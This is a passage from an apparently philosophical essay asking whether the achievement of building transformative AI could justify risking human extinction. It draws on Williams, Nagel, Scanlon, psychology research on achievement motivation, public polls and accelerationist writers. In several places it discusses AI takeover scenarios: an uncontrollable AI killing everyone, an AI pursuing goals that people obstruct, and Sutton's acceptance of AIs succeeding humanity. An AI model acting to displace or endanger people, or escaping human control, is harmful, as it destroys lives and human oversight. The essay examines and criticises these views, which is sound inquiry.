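A gambler can reply that nothing can undo an achievement once it is complete. Johnston makes a similar point to console people about the end of humanity. He suggests that if even a few people come close to the joy of understanding nature, that alone may make the human enterprise worthwhile, and the rest of the future is a "well-earned bonus". Altshuler discusses a theory of time that goes further, in which the past is as real as the present, so everything anyone has done is in a sense there for ever. Altshuler thinks this is a poor substitute for being remembered, because nobody could read this record of the past.

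The permanence of achievements is a good reason to deny that *all* value depends on humanity's survival. The first ascent of Everest would still have been difficult and skilful if everyone died tomorrow. But permanence preserves only the value of what people have finished, and only the part of that value that does not depend on later use. A vaccine completed the day before an asteroid wipes out humanity would have the value that Bradford finds in effort and competence, but it would protect hardly anyone from disease. Transformative AI would also lose its usefulness if everyone died. And if the attempt to build it kills everyone before it works, there will be no finished achievement whose value could last.

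The reply also makes the gamble less urgent. If finished achievements are safe for ever, then Beethoven's Ninth and the eradication of smallpox are already safe, along with much else in history. But extinction threatens everything still unfinished. Johnston's bonus is worth having, even if earlier generations have already made the human enterprise worthwhile.

Someone might instead point out that a machine could kill everyone in an instant. Nobody would then live through the gloom of James's infertile world, because nobody would know that humanity was ending. The claim about feelings concerns people who know what is coming, so it would not directly apply. Nor would anyone feel the grief and fear that Cholbi thinks may explain much of our distress at the idea of a last generation.

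But work can be wasted even if people never learn that humanity is about to end, as Scheffler's drug example shows. A cancer researcher who dies in a sudden extinction has still spent years on a cure that will help nobody. Cholbi notes that even people who think only experiences matter can count the good experiences that death takes away. A sudden end is also worse in one respect, because Timmerman's optimism depends on people having years to find other worthwhile work.

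The most promising reply is that Scheffler's characters know the end is certain and near, while a gamble brings only a chance of extinction. People have lived with such a chance before. Altshuler describes how, in 1961, *Life* and *Time* pictured Americans leaving their shelters a few days after a nuclear attack and rebuilding. The political thinker Hans Morgenthau challenged this optimism in an essay that year. He argued that people cope with death by leaving something behind for others, and that a nuclear war would destroy both those people and what was left to them. He thought even the possibility of such a war changed the meaning of death. Yet people kept having children and looking for cures throughout the Cold War, so a chance of extinction evidently doesn't bring on the apathy that James imagined.

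The reply therefore succeeds against the claim about feelings, at least when the risk is modest or people rarely think about it. It reduces the loss of value but doesn't remove it, and the break-even formula already allows for this. For a researcher whose cure is thirty years away, a 2 percent chance of extinction may matter less than the chance of losing her funding. But a 50 percent risk halves the chance that her work will ever help patients, even if she had no part in deciding to take that risk.

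## Whether success could justify risking other people's lives

One way to defend risking people's lives without their consent is to say that success would justify it afterwards. The British philosopher Bernard Williams examined this kind of justification in 1976, using a simplified story about the painter Paul Gauguin.

### The painter who has to succeed

Williams's Gauguin deserts his family to live in Tahiti, where he hopes to become a great artist. He cares about his family and knows how his leaving will harm them, but he cannot know whether he has the talent. Williams argues that only success could justify his choice. Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, points out that this claim is cautious. Gauguin has a *basis* for thinking that he was justified if he succeeds, and none if he fails.

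Williams doubts that any rule could have given Gauguin permission in advance to leave his family. A rule that lets great artists do so is no use to a man who doesn't yet know whether he is one. A rule for people who are convinced of their greatness would reward self-delusion. Williams thinks requiring a reasonable conviction would be no better, and asks whether Gauguin is supposed to consult professors of art. If AI builders think they may risk everyone's lives because they feel sure they can control the machine, they are relying on the rule that rewards self-delusion.

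Williams also thinks it matters how a project fails. If Gauguin is injured on the voyage and can never paint again, his family has suffered for nothing, but he never learns whether he was wrong to go. Williams calls this extrinsic failure, and says it leaves the choice without a justification. If Gauguin paints for years and turns out to be mediocre, the failure is intrinsic, and it shows that the choice was unjustified. If a war destroyed an AI company's computers, the failure would be extrinsic. If its AI killed everyone because nobody could control it, the failure would be intrinsic, since the builders had staked everyone's lives on being able to control it.

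A Cosmist might reason that if great paintings can justify deserting a family, a great enough machine can justify endangering humanity. Lang finds that the idea that the value of the art justifies Gauguin in leaving his family doesn't fit what Williams wrote. If only the paintings counted, it would make no difference whether Gauguin failed through injury or lack of talent, but Williams thinks it does. Williams also denies that the case simply shows artistic value outweighing moral value.

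In *Moral Luck*, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel agrees with Williams that luck affects how people judge each other. A driver who has neglected his brakes will blame himself only slightly if nothing happens, but far more if a child runs into the road and he can't stop, although he was equally negligent either way. Nagel calls it moral luck when people judge someone morally for something that depends partly on factors outside that person's control.

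But Nagel doubts that Gauguin is an example. If success settles how Gauguin feels about his choice without justifying it to anyone else, then perhaps his deepest feelings about it are not moral ones. A real moral verdict would follow from a conditional judgement that anyone could have made beforehand, such as "if I leave and become a great painter, success will justify me". By that standard, defenders of the achievement argument would have to show, before the outcome is known, that safely building transformative AI would justify having risked everyone's lives. Nagel also says that some acts are "so risky, that no results can make them all right". He doesn't say how risky, but an act with a substantial chance of killing everyone seems an obvious candidate.

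Williams himself holds that even if Gauguin succeeds, he has no right to expect his family to accept his justification, and their complaints remain fair. People who love the paintings have reason to be glad that he left, but he did not abandon them as he did his family.

A defender of the AI gamble could reply that Gauguin's family loses him whether or not he succeeds, while a successful AI project might leave everyone alive and better off, with nothing to complain about. Another of Williams's examples answers this. He says a trustee may not gamble with money held for children, even if they would get all the winnings, and that winning does not begin to remove the objection. AI builders are more like the trustee than like Gauguin, because most of what they would be staking belongs to other people.

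### Ground projects and other people

Gauguin's commitment to painting is an example of what Williams calls a "ground project". As Piper explains in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a ground project gives a person's life meaning and a reason to continue it. It may conflict radically with morality, but it need not be selfish. It can be devotion to a cause or to another person. De Garis's wish to build artilects, which persisted despite his nightmares about them, looks like a ground project.

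Williams used the idea to criticize utilitarianism. In one of his examples, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), George can take a job making weapons of mass destruction. If he refuses, his family will be poor and somebody who will do more harm will take the job. Under utilitarianism, George should accept. Williams objects to how utilitarians reach this answer, though he does not say the answer is wrong. He thinks they treat George as a channel for everyone's projects and ignore his special relation to his own actions.

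Kagan (1982) describes the common view that people have some room to pursue their own projects even when they could do more good another way. A cellist may practise on a Saturday instead of working an extra shift and giving the pay to charity. But this permission to use her own time doesn't allow her to take a stranger's savings to buy a better cello.

A ground project therefore gives its holder no authority over anyone else. Williams's theory of reasons supports this conclusion. He thinks people have a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about, or could come to care about by sound reasoning. An engineer's longing to build a godlike machine gives the engineer a reason to work on it, but it gives no reason to a farmer who has never wanted one and wouldn't after thinking it over.

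The farmer has ground projects too, such as raising her daughter and improving her land. If the engineer risks her life for his project, he is treating that life as his to bet, much as Williams accuses utilitarians of treating George as a channel. A ban on building AI would sacrifice the engineer's project to hers, as he could object, and that is a serious loss for someone who has given thirty years to the work. But he would be alive to find other work, while extinction would end his projects and everyone else's.

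### Why only survivors get to judge

Only survivors can look back on a gamble with extinction. Suppose 100 civilizations each take a 50 percent risk of dying out. About 50 survive, and their historians all record a gamble that paid off. If the risk had been only 1 percent, about 99 would survive and their historians would record the same thing, so the success they record can't show how large the risk was. Gauguin's choice to leave his family and paint is easier to study, because people can look for bad painters who did the same and ask the families what they think.

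Häggström gives the example of the first atomic test, in July 1945. Beforehand, some physicists in the American bomb programme worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, though most of them thought this very unlikely. Three physicists who studied the question agreed, but in a report dated 1946 they called further work "highly desirable". The programme had gone ahead with the test anyway. Scientists now know from physics that the atmosphere couldn't have ignited. They could not have learned from everyone's survival alone that the risk was zero rather than 5 percent.

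Survival is still some evidence that the risk was low. Suppose people thought beforehand that a gamble was equally likely to carry a 1 percent or a 50 percent risk of death. After surviving, they should be about two-thirds confident that the risk was 1 percent, because they were more likely to survive a small risk. There is still a one-in-three chance that it was 50 percent. People celebrating a success may easily forget this, and someone planning the next gamble may cite the last one as proof of good judgement.

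Regret is no better a guide to whether the risk was justified. Williams thinks success changes the standpoint from which Gauguin looks back, because his later life gets much of its meaning from his art. People who owed long lives and new knowledge to AI might be just as grateful that its builders took the risk. Their gratitude could be sincere, but if the risk had gone badly, the people it killed would have had no say. Lang objects that a lack of regret may be better evidence about the person than about whether the decision was right. He imagines a Gauguin who achieves very little as a painter but still decides that the journey was worthwhile.

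Extinction makes this objection stronger. A failed painter is still alive to regret what he did, but a builder whose machine suddenly kills everyone dies too. He can therefore be fairly sure that he will never regret the gamble, however reckless it is.

### Asking the passengers

If hindsight can't settle the matter, the people at risk could be asked beforehand. Häggström imagines you in a taxi with your two closest family members when a bridge ahead begins to open for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, so of course you say no.

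Häggström compares this with the decision OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, faced in 2025 about whether to release GPT-5. Nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk, and eight billion lives were at stake rather than four. Altman had also asked few or none of those people for permission, while the taxi driver at least asks. Häggström concludes that Altman had an even stronger duty to hold back. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and humanity survived, but for the reasons above this is limited evidence about the size of the risk.

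The taxi case is an imperfect test of consent because the driver's offer is also a terrible bargain. For a passenger with 40 years to live, a 1 percent risk of death shortens life by nearly five months on average, to save five minutes. Häggström acknowledges that a new AI model could do far more good than that. A better test would put a man having a heart attack in the front seat and the hospital across the bridge. He begs the driver to jump, but the healthy passengers in the back refuse. On average, the jump might now save more years of life than it loses, but it is hard to believe that this entitles the driver to ignore the other passengers' refusal.

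In medicine, patients give informed consent and can refuse treatment. Häggström reports that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson sees a problem with extending this rule to large engineering projects. If everyone affected has a veto, one person can stop a dam or a railway, and most large projects become impossible. Without a veto, people can't opt out, so Hansson thinks it is wrong to call the arrangement informed consent.

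Häggström accepts that individual consent won't work at this scale and proposes democratic consent instead. That would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. He wrote in August 2025 that neither condition was met. By the autumn of 2026, data centers had become a prominent issue in major American races, but a campaign about where to put data centers doesn't give voters a choice about whether to risk extinction.

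Democratic consent would be a great improvement on a decision by a few executives, but it has gaps. The leading AI companies are in the United States, and the roughly 96 percent of the world's people who live elsewhere would have no vote in its elections. Russell's objection on behalf of countries outside the nuclear quarrel applies to them too. Children couldn't vote either, though they have the most years to lose. A majority can fairly tax a minority that voted against the tax, but it is much less clear that a majority can fairly impose a risk of death on a minority for the sake of an achievement.

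### What each person could reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. He compares objections one person at a time, so many small benefits to different people don't add up to outweigh one person's grave loss. But an objection has to be reasonable, so contractualism doesn't give everyone a veto over every risk. Someone who wanted to ban cars because of the risk to pedestrians would have to consider how much a ban would burden everyone else, and how much he himself gains from ambulances and deliveries.

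Scanlon's contractualism is especially hard to reconcile with the achievement argument because it counts only reasons that people have on their own behalf. Nobody can reject a principle by appealing to the supposed value of artilects apart from anyone's life. A builder can complain that caution would frustrate his ambition, but a 20-year-old woman who does not want to take the risk can complain that it may kill her. If she would otherwise live another 60 years, a 10 percent risk of immediate death shortens her life expectancy by six years. Her complaint is clearly stronger, so a contractualist should reject a gamble taken for the sake of achievement alone.

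The verdict could change if success brought longer life. Suppose waiting ten years would cut the risk from 10 percent to 3 percent, and success would let everyone live for centuries, as in Bostrom's model. Waiting would raise the young woman's chance of benefiting from 90 percent to about 96 percent. But an 80-year-old man with a one-in-three chance of living another decade would see his chance fall from 90 percent to about 32 percent. If contractualists compare what each of them stands to lose, his complaint against waiting is stronger than her complaint against going ahead now. Contractualists disagree about whether to discount a complaint by the probability of harm, as this calculation does. A Cosmist could also reject the approach altogether, since Scanlon means it to cover only what people owe to one another, not everything of value.

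### What the public says it wants

Recent American polls suggest that most people want AI companies to slow down. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll of US adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control, while about half said the same about promoting technological innovation.

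CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances. That position is close to wanting to wait until AI is more likely to turn out well.

Another poll seems to show more tolerance of the danger. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered US voters surveyed between May 29 and June 3, 2026 thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all those surveyed named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed thought extinction was likely and did not name AI among their top two issues.

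The "don't care" in Jain's title is a stronger claim than these answers support. Someone who can name only two issues may choose rent and medical bills because those are due this month, or because they doubt that any politician would do much about AI. People can also believe a disaster is likely without agreeing to risk it, just as they can expect a war without supporting one.

None of these three polls asked what chance of extinction people would accept, so they can't be used to estimate the public's Faust parameter, to use Aaronson's term, and neither can de Garis's show of hands. A better question would state the probability, describe the benefit and include the option of waiting. Answers would depend heavily on the benefit, since someone who would accept a 1 percent risk to cure her child's cancer might accept none for a theory of quantum gravity.

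## How the desire to achieve affects judgement of risk

De Garis lay awake persuading himself that artilects were worth the danger. Psychologists have studied whether wanting to achieve something changes which risks people take and how large those risks seem.

### The attraction of an even chance

Atkinson (1957), in *Motivational Determinants of Risk-Taking Behavior*, proposed that a task attracts someone according to three things multiplied together: how strongly the person wants to succeed, how likely success seems, and how much pride it would bring. He assumed that harder tasks bring more pride. If P is the chance of success, pride is 1 − P, and the pull of the task is

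motive × P × (1 − P)

With the motive set at 1, a task with a 90 percent chance of success has a pull of only 0.09, because people take little pride in doing something easy. A task with a 10 percent chance also has a pull of 0.09, because success is so unlikely. The pull is strongest, at 0.25, when the chance of success is 50 percent.

Fear of failure follows the same curve in the opposite direction. Failing at something easy is more embarrassing, so Atkinson set the shame of failure equal to P, the chance of success, and multiplied it by the chance of failing. People whose fear outweighs their desire to succeed would rather not compete. If they have to, Atkinson predicted that they would choose either a very easy task or a nearly impossible one, where failure brings little shame.

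The formula leaves out harm to other people. It counts only embarrassment as a consequence of failure, whether a ring misses a peg or a bridge falls with people on it. Atkinson meant the model for situations in which only pride and shame matter, and he accepted that other motives could also affect a choice. Suppose we subtract a harm H, measured on the same scale as the motive, whenever the attempt fails. The most attractive chance of success then rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + H/2. If H is 0.5, the person prefers a 75 percent chance, and if H is 1 or more, no task with any chance of failure is attractive. So under this model, ambitious people prefer even odds only if they give little weight to what failure would do to others.

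The model also implies that making a project safer can make it less exciting. Raising the chance of success from 50 to 90 percent cuts the pull from 0.25 to 0.09, unless the builder takes pride in safety as the difficult task. Success also weakens the pull, because a task seems easier once someone has done it. Atkinson therefore expected ambitious people to keep looking for harder tasks.

The psychologist Joel Raynor changed the model by adding up the pull of every step that depends on the present one. "Life is not a ring toss", as the lecture notes of the Personality Project, a teaching website, put it. A psychology student has to pass one course to take the next, and then needs a degree, a job and tenure. Suppose there are ten steps, with the same chance of success at each. The total pull is about 2.1 if that chance is 90 percent and only 0.67 if it is 50 percent, whereas for a single task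 the 50 percent chance has the stronger pull. Extinction would end every later step, so even someone who cared only about achievement would have a motive for caution, provided they looked beyond the present project.

### Testing the preference for even odds

Psychologists usually measure the desire to achieve indirectly. Macmillan's *Achievement Needs* describes a common test in which people make up stories about ambiguous pictures. Psychologists treat stories full of characters striving for success as a sign of this desire.

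Atkinson reported several early experiments that supported his model. In one, five-year-olds threw rings at a peg from any distance they liked. Children with a strong desire to achieve more often chose a moderate distance, while the others more often stood right over the peg or very far away. In another experiment, adults chose between bets with the same expected value, such as a certain 30 cents or a one-in-six chance of $1.80. Those with a stronger desire to achieve chose the middle odds more often. Skill could not affect the outcome of these bets, so people can apparently be attracted to beating the odds even when there is nothing to achieve.

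In two of the experiments, the high scorers' motivation peaked when their chance of success was about one in three, rather than one in two. Atkinson suggested that a strong desire to succeed raises people's estimate of their chances, so that one in three feels like an even chance. Atkinson, Bastian and colleagues (1960), in *The Achievement Motive, Goal Setting, and Probability Preferences*, likewise proposed that such people may expect success more strongly than the facts warrant. Some independent evidence supported this, since high scorers also expected better results on unfamiliar tasks. Atkinson thought that repeated experience would reduce the bias, but people can't get repeated experience with gambles that risk extinction.

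Motivation could peak at a one-in-three chance of success even if people estimated their odds perfectly, so the peak doesn't prove that anyone misjudged them. If pride in success rises with the square of the difficulty, motivation is P × (1 − P)², where P is the chance of success, and this is greatest when P is exactly one in three.

In *An Attributional Analysis of Achievement Motivation*, Weiner and Kukla (1970) called the preference for middling odds perhaps the best-documented finding from Atkinson's theory, but they doubted that pride explained it. They asked 76 students to judge people who had passed or failed various tasks. The fewer others had passed, the more the students credited a success to the person's ability or effort. A task that half of people fail therefore reveals the most about whoever attempts it, and Weiner and Kukla suggested that ambitious people want this information.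 If so, ambitious people should have little interest in risking extinction to test their ability, because if they failed, nobody would be left to learn the result.

In *Achievement Motivation and the Dynamics of Task Difficulty Choices*, Slade and Rush (1991) described the support for Atkinson's prediction as weak. They had 126 students watch simulated aircraft instruments and react to abnormal readings at one of five levels of difficulty. They adjusted the middle level to give each student an even chance of success. The students who wanted success more than they feared failure first chose an average level of 2.727, and the more fearful students chose 2.733. Both groups then moved to harder levels, but the first group did so faster. By the last choice, the averages were 3.59 and 3.22, a small difference of about 0.28 standard deviations.

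The setting may also matter. *Risk Taking and Performance in Relation to Achievement Related Motives* reports that success-oriented people preferred middling odds when they competed with peers, but not when adults evaluated them. AI companies also compete with peers, but participants in all of these experiments risked only pride or small sums of money.

### Whether entrepreneurs take more risk

Founders of AI companies have more in common with other entrepreneurs than with students in screen-based experiments. Entrepreneurs score higher than managers on the desire to achieve, and the gap is wider for those who founded their own companies. Researchers disagree about whether entrepreneurs also take more risk than managers.

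*Risk Taking Propensity of Entrepreneurs* (Brockhaus, 1980) used a questionnaire about imaginary people facing a choice, such as an engineer who could leave a secure job for a new company. Respondents gave the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the risky option. This is close to stating a tolerable risk, though the risk falls on the imaginary person making the choice. The results suggested that willingness to take risks may not set entrepreneurs apart from managers.

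In 2001 the management researchers Wayne Stewart and Philip Roth pooled 12 studies and concluded that entrepreneurs take more risk than managers, especially entrepreneurs who want their companies to grow. John Miner and Nambury Raju replied in 2004 with 14 studies that the first analysis left out, which suggested the opposite.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure risk-taking. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Entrepreneurship* reports an experiment with 2,288 entrepreneurs, managers and employees. The entrepreneurs described themselves as less averse to risk than the others did, but when their choices had real payoffs, they differed only in being less loss-averse, meaning that possible losses deterred them less. Founders' reputation for boldness may therefore exaggerate how much their risk-taking differs from other people's. Lower loss aversion could still matter for AI,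 where the possible loss is everything, but someone less deterred by losing their own money won't necessarily risk strangers' lives.

### Believing what one can defend

Atkinson's suggestion that desire distorts people's estimates is part of a larger body of research on motivated reasoning, in which wanting a certain conclusion affects how people reach it. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argues that people adopt the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. They don't notice that their wishes have guided their search for a justification, or that a different wish might have led them to equally good reasons for the opposite view.

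Kunda tested this in 1987 with an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men who consumed a lot weren't sceptical, which suggests that the women's doubts didn't come from knowing more about caffeine. The difference among women appeared only when the article described the danger as serious, so the women who doubted it were those with the most to lose if it was true.

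A 1951 experiment shows that desire can influence people's predictions without making them ignore the odds. Children guessed whether they would draw a picture card from a pack. More of them expected a picture when pictures won them a point than when pictures lost them one. But they knew how many pictures each pack contained, and they predicted pictures more often when there were more of them.

The results of many older studies of this kind could have another explanation. Smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by a government report on the dangers of smoking, but they may have smoked because they already believed it was fairly safe. Trying harder to be accurate may not remove the bias. Kunda suspected that people who also want a particular answer may use the extra effort to build a better case for it, though nobody had tested this properly when she wrote.

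### Two ways to make a gamble look acceptable

The desire to achieve could affect a builder's decision about AI by changing her estimate of the danger or the value she places on success. Suppose she values extinction at 0, not gambling at 1 and success at 1.05. The break-even risk of extinction is then about 4.8 percent, so if she thinks the real risk is 10 percent, she should stop. She could justify continuing, without lying to herself, by finding reasons to lower her estimate to 4 percent. Or she could keep the estimate and sincerely decide, after thinking about everything AI might discover, that success is worth 1.2, which raises the break-even risk to about 17 percent.

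Experts' estimates of the danger vary enough to allow the first change. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median of the 1,321 answers as 5 percent and the mean as 16.2 percent. A builder who wants a low number can cite the median as honestly as a critic can cite the mean.

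People's estimates also vary with their work. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3. Motivated reasoning could explain this, since engineers may want to believe their work is safe and safety researchers may want to believe theirs is necessary. But people who already think AI is dangerous are also more likely to go into safety research. Neither survey asked experts how much danger they would accept in exchange for success.

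The value of success is even easier to adjust, because no observation could show whether completing science is worth 1.05 or 1.2. Hsee (1996) proposes in *Elastic Justification* that when the proper considerations are vague, people are influenced more by considerations they know they should ignore. A builder may know that his own fame shouldn't count, but it can still affect how large he thinks the benefits to humanity will be.

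Believing that AI is coming anyway may have a similar effect. In a 1960 experiment that Kunda describes, people who became convinced that certain events were likely came to see them as more desirable, presumably because they wanted to expect a pleasant future. Someone resigned to transformative AI could come to admire it in the same way.

### How people judge extinction

How bad people judge extinction to be also depends on what they have in mind at the time. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's comparison between a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone and one that kills everyone. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second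 outcomes or between the second and third. Choosing the second difference meant finding extinction *uniquely* bad.

Each group read a different version. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, people became unable to have children instead of dying. A third added a reminder about the long-term consequences. The last said that if humanity survived, even after losing 80 percent of its people, it would reach a very long future without war, crime or depression.

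| Version | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and his colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the lost future. Their results seem to support Parfit's view, since most people came to share it once they pictured a future worth having. The last version also included a sentence saying that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so that sentence, rather than the promise of happiness, may explain some of the final increase.

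The participants didn't have to risk anything to get the wonderful future in the experiment. In the break-even formula, that future was part of the value of *not* gambling, so it made extinction a greater loss without making any gamble more attractive. An AI enthusiast might describe an equally wonderful future as a reason to accept the danger. The experiment didn't measure how many people would risk extinction if that were the only way to reach such a future.

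*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports newer studies in which the loss of all human progress was among the reasons people most strongly endorsed for thinking extinction bad. For many people, then, valuing achievement is a reason to avoid extinction. The median American in one of these surveys put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, but thought it would have to reach 30 percent before preventing it should be society's highest priority. As with the polls on AI, giving a danger low priority doesn't mean accepting it.

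Coleman and colleagues also gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, including the lesson that unlikely disasters can deserve priority when the stakes are high enough. The training didn't change how highly participants ranked preventing extinction against healthcare, education and other issues, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent, compared with 12 percent among people who had no training. They may have adjusted the probability to fit a priority they already held, or they may have thought about the odds more carefully. The participants were members of the public, and none of the experiments described here tested AI developers deciding whether to risk extinction. Developers have a far stronger motive to adjust their estimates to fit what they already want, but they also know more about the technology.

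## Achievement and extinction in accelerationist writing

Accelerationist writers argue for building AI as fast as possible. They can deny that AI might cause extinction, say that delay would be more dangerous, or admit the danger and accept it. Only those who accept it for the sake of the achievement are making the achievement argument. Accelerationists often write about greatness, but they rarely say that achieving it would justify extinction.

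### Greatness without the danger

The American investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) funds technology companies, wrote the best-known accelerationist text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). In it, he calls technology "the glory of human ambition and achievement". He believes in greatness, adventure and "leaps into the unknown", and counts "anti-achievement" and "anti-greatness" among his enemies. He also paraphrases the Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who in 1909 wanted poetry to be a violent attack on the unknown, but replaces poetry with technology.

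Andreessen comes closest to putting greatness above survival when he quotes Nietzsche on the "Last Man", a comfortable creature who has stopped wanting to create anything. The Last Man "lives longest", and his species is as hard to get rid of as the flea. Andreessen names this creature as an enemy. He still wants humanity to have a long history, although the passage could be read as preferring a short heroic history to a long dull one. He hopes for a population of 50 billion, and then far more as humanity settles other planets. Much of the manifesto is about cheap energy, falling prices and rising wages.

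Andreessen sees no conflict between greatness and survival because he dismisses the danger. The phrase "existential risk" appears in his manifesto only in a list of names for what he calls a "mass demoralization campaign", beside "sustainability" and "tech ethics". In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which a16z published earlier the same year, he argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. He says it has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also complains that people who fear extinction don't say what observation would prove them wrong.

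The complaint about testing is partly fair, since nobody can run the experiment that would settle the question. But Andreessen's confident denial can't be tested either, and researchers can test smaller claims, such as whether a system will disobey an instruction to stop. The toaster argument is weaker. A chess program reliably traps the other player's king without being alive or feeling hostility. An AI system could likewise be dangerous if it pursued a goal that people happened to obstruct.

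Andreessen also says that delay is dangerous. In the manifesto he writes that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and he calls the deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder". In the earlier essay he says the greatest risk is that China will dominate AI. The claim about murder resembles Bostrom's calculation of the lives lost by waiting, but Bostrom weighs those deaths against the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, whereas Andreessen assumes that chance is about zero. By the same reasoning, a company that releases a lethal AI presumably commits murder too, so the size of the risk matters.

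Andreessen's praise of courage fits badly with his denial that AI is dangerous. Polar explorers needed courage because some of them froze to death. If AI poses as little threat as he says, building it takes talent, money and long hours, but not much bravery. He may mean the real risks that investors and founders take with their savings and careers. In that case he supports the first step of the achievement argument, that such technology is a supreme achievement, and perhaps the second, since he finds the satisfaction of building something new more lasting than wealth or fame. He does not claim that the achievement could outweigh everyone's lives. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed the manifesto on the firm's podcast, and the firm reposted the episode on January 1, 2026.

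### The "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", is a movement whose name plays on effective altruism. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* traces it to a few Twitter users who took credit for inventing a philosophy at the end of May 2022. One of them, "Beff Jezos", was the physicist Guillaume Verdon. One of the founding texts, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, appeared in his newsletter that July.

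The argument starts from physics. Matter tends to arrange itself so as to capture energy and disperse it. Living things are good at this, so evolution favours those that spread. Intelligence helps them find more energy, and markets steer resources to whoever uses them best. The universe is therefore biased towards larger and smarter civilizations, and e/acc aims to follow this "will of the universe". It has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so it welcomes intelligence in computer chips as much as intelligence in brains. Verdon and some others in the movement expect intelligence will have to leave biology behind to reach the stars.

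A reader replied to the post with a story about a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer, but instead explains that the universe wills her to die so that the nutrients in her body can feed younger things. This is a good reply, because even if physics predicts that something will happen, people still have to decide whether they want it. And if the universe favours smarter civilizations as strongly as the *Notes* claim, those civilizations should arise without anyone's help.

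The *Notes* address the worry that intelligent machines might be "zombies", which act cleverly but feel nothing. They dismiss this worry on the grounds that conscious minds would outcompete zombies, but offer no evidence. Bacteria have thrived for billions of years without, as far as anyone knows, feeling anything, and a machine that used no energy on feelings might well outcompete a conscious one. The *Notes* do not say that it would be acceptable for everyone to die, but asking only whether the replacements would be conscious ignores what happens to the people they replace.

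The goal in the *Notes* is more intelligence in the universe, not an accomplishment. The civilization described there adapts by itself, and people contribute mainly by stopping regulators from interfering. Its growth is much like that of Bradford's acorn, which achieves nothing by becoming an oak. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes an e/acc manifesto's claim that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". This claim is a forecast, like de Garis's two "passive" reasons.

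Some observers doubt that the philosophy explains much. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes both e/acc and effective altruism as a thin veneer over the technology industry's old impulses. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* is friendlier and presents accelerationism as an overdue answer to years of gloom in Silicon Valley. Both could be right about different people, and neither explanation requires those people to have an opinion about extinction. A founder may like e/acc because it justifies his business plan, and a young engineer because she is tired of hearing that her work is harmful.

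### Sutton's acceptance

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta is a more serious case. He helped found reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error, and received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 2025. Amii's *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022) describes what he sees as the prize, the grand achievement of understanding intelligence well enough to create or become beings of greater intelligence.

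In September 2025 Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it is inevitable for AI, or people enhanced by it, to succeed humanity. He gave four reasons:

1. No government or organization can impose a single plan on the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

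The last of these claims is the most doubtful, since brilliant physicists do not usually run countries. But the gap in intelligence between people and chimpanzees is much larger than the gap between a physicist and a president, and chimpanzees now live where people let them. Even if Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, he has not said when it will happen. It could come in 20 years or 500, and its inevitability is no reason to want it sooner.

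Sutton calls understanding the mind a great success for science and the humanities, and thinks people should be proud of starting a new stage in the history of the universe. In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, some planets can give rise to life, and life is now giving rise to things that it designs. He says people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or see them as strangers and be horrified. In his February talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) said people should embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

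In October 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* published an essay by David Price about people he called "Cheerful Apocalyptics". Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts the essay at length. Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton replied that he sees nothing sacred in human DNA and that most species go extinct. He thought "it would be OK" if people really were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could".

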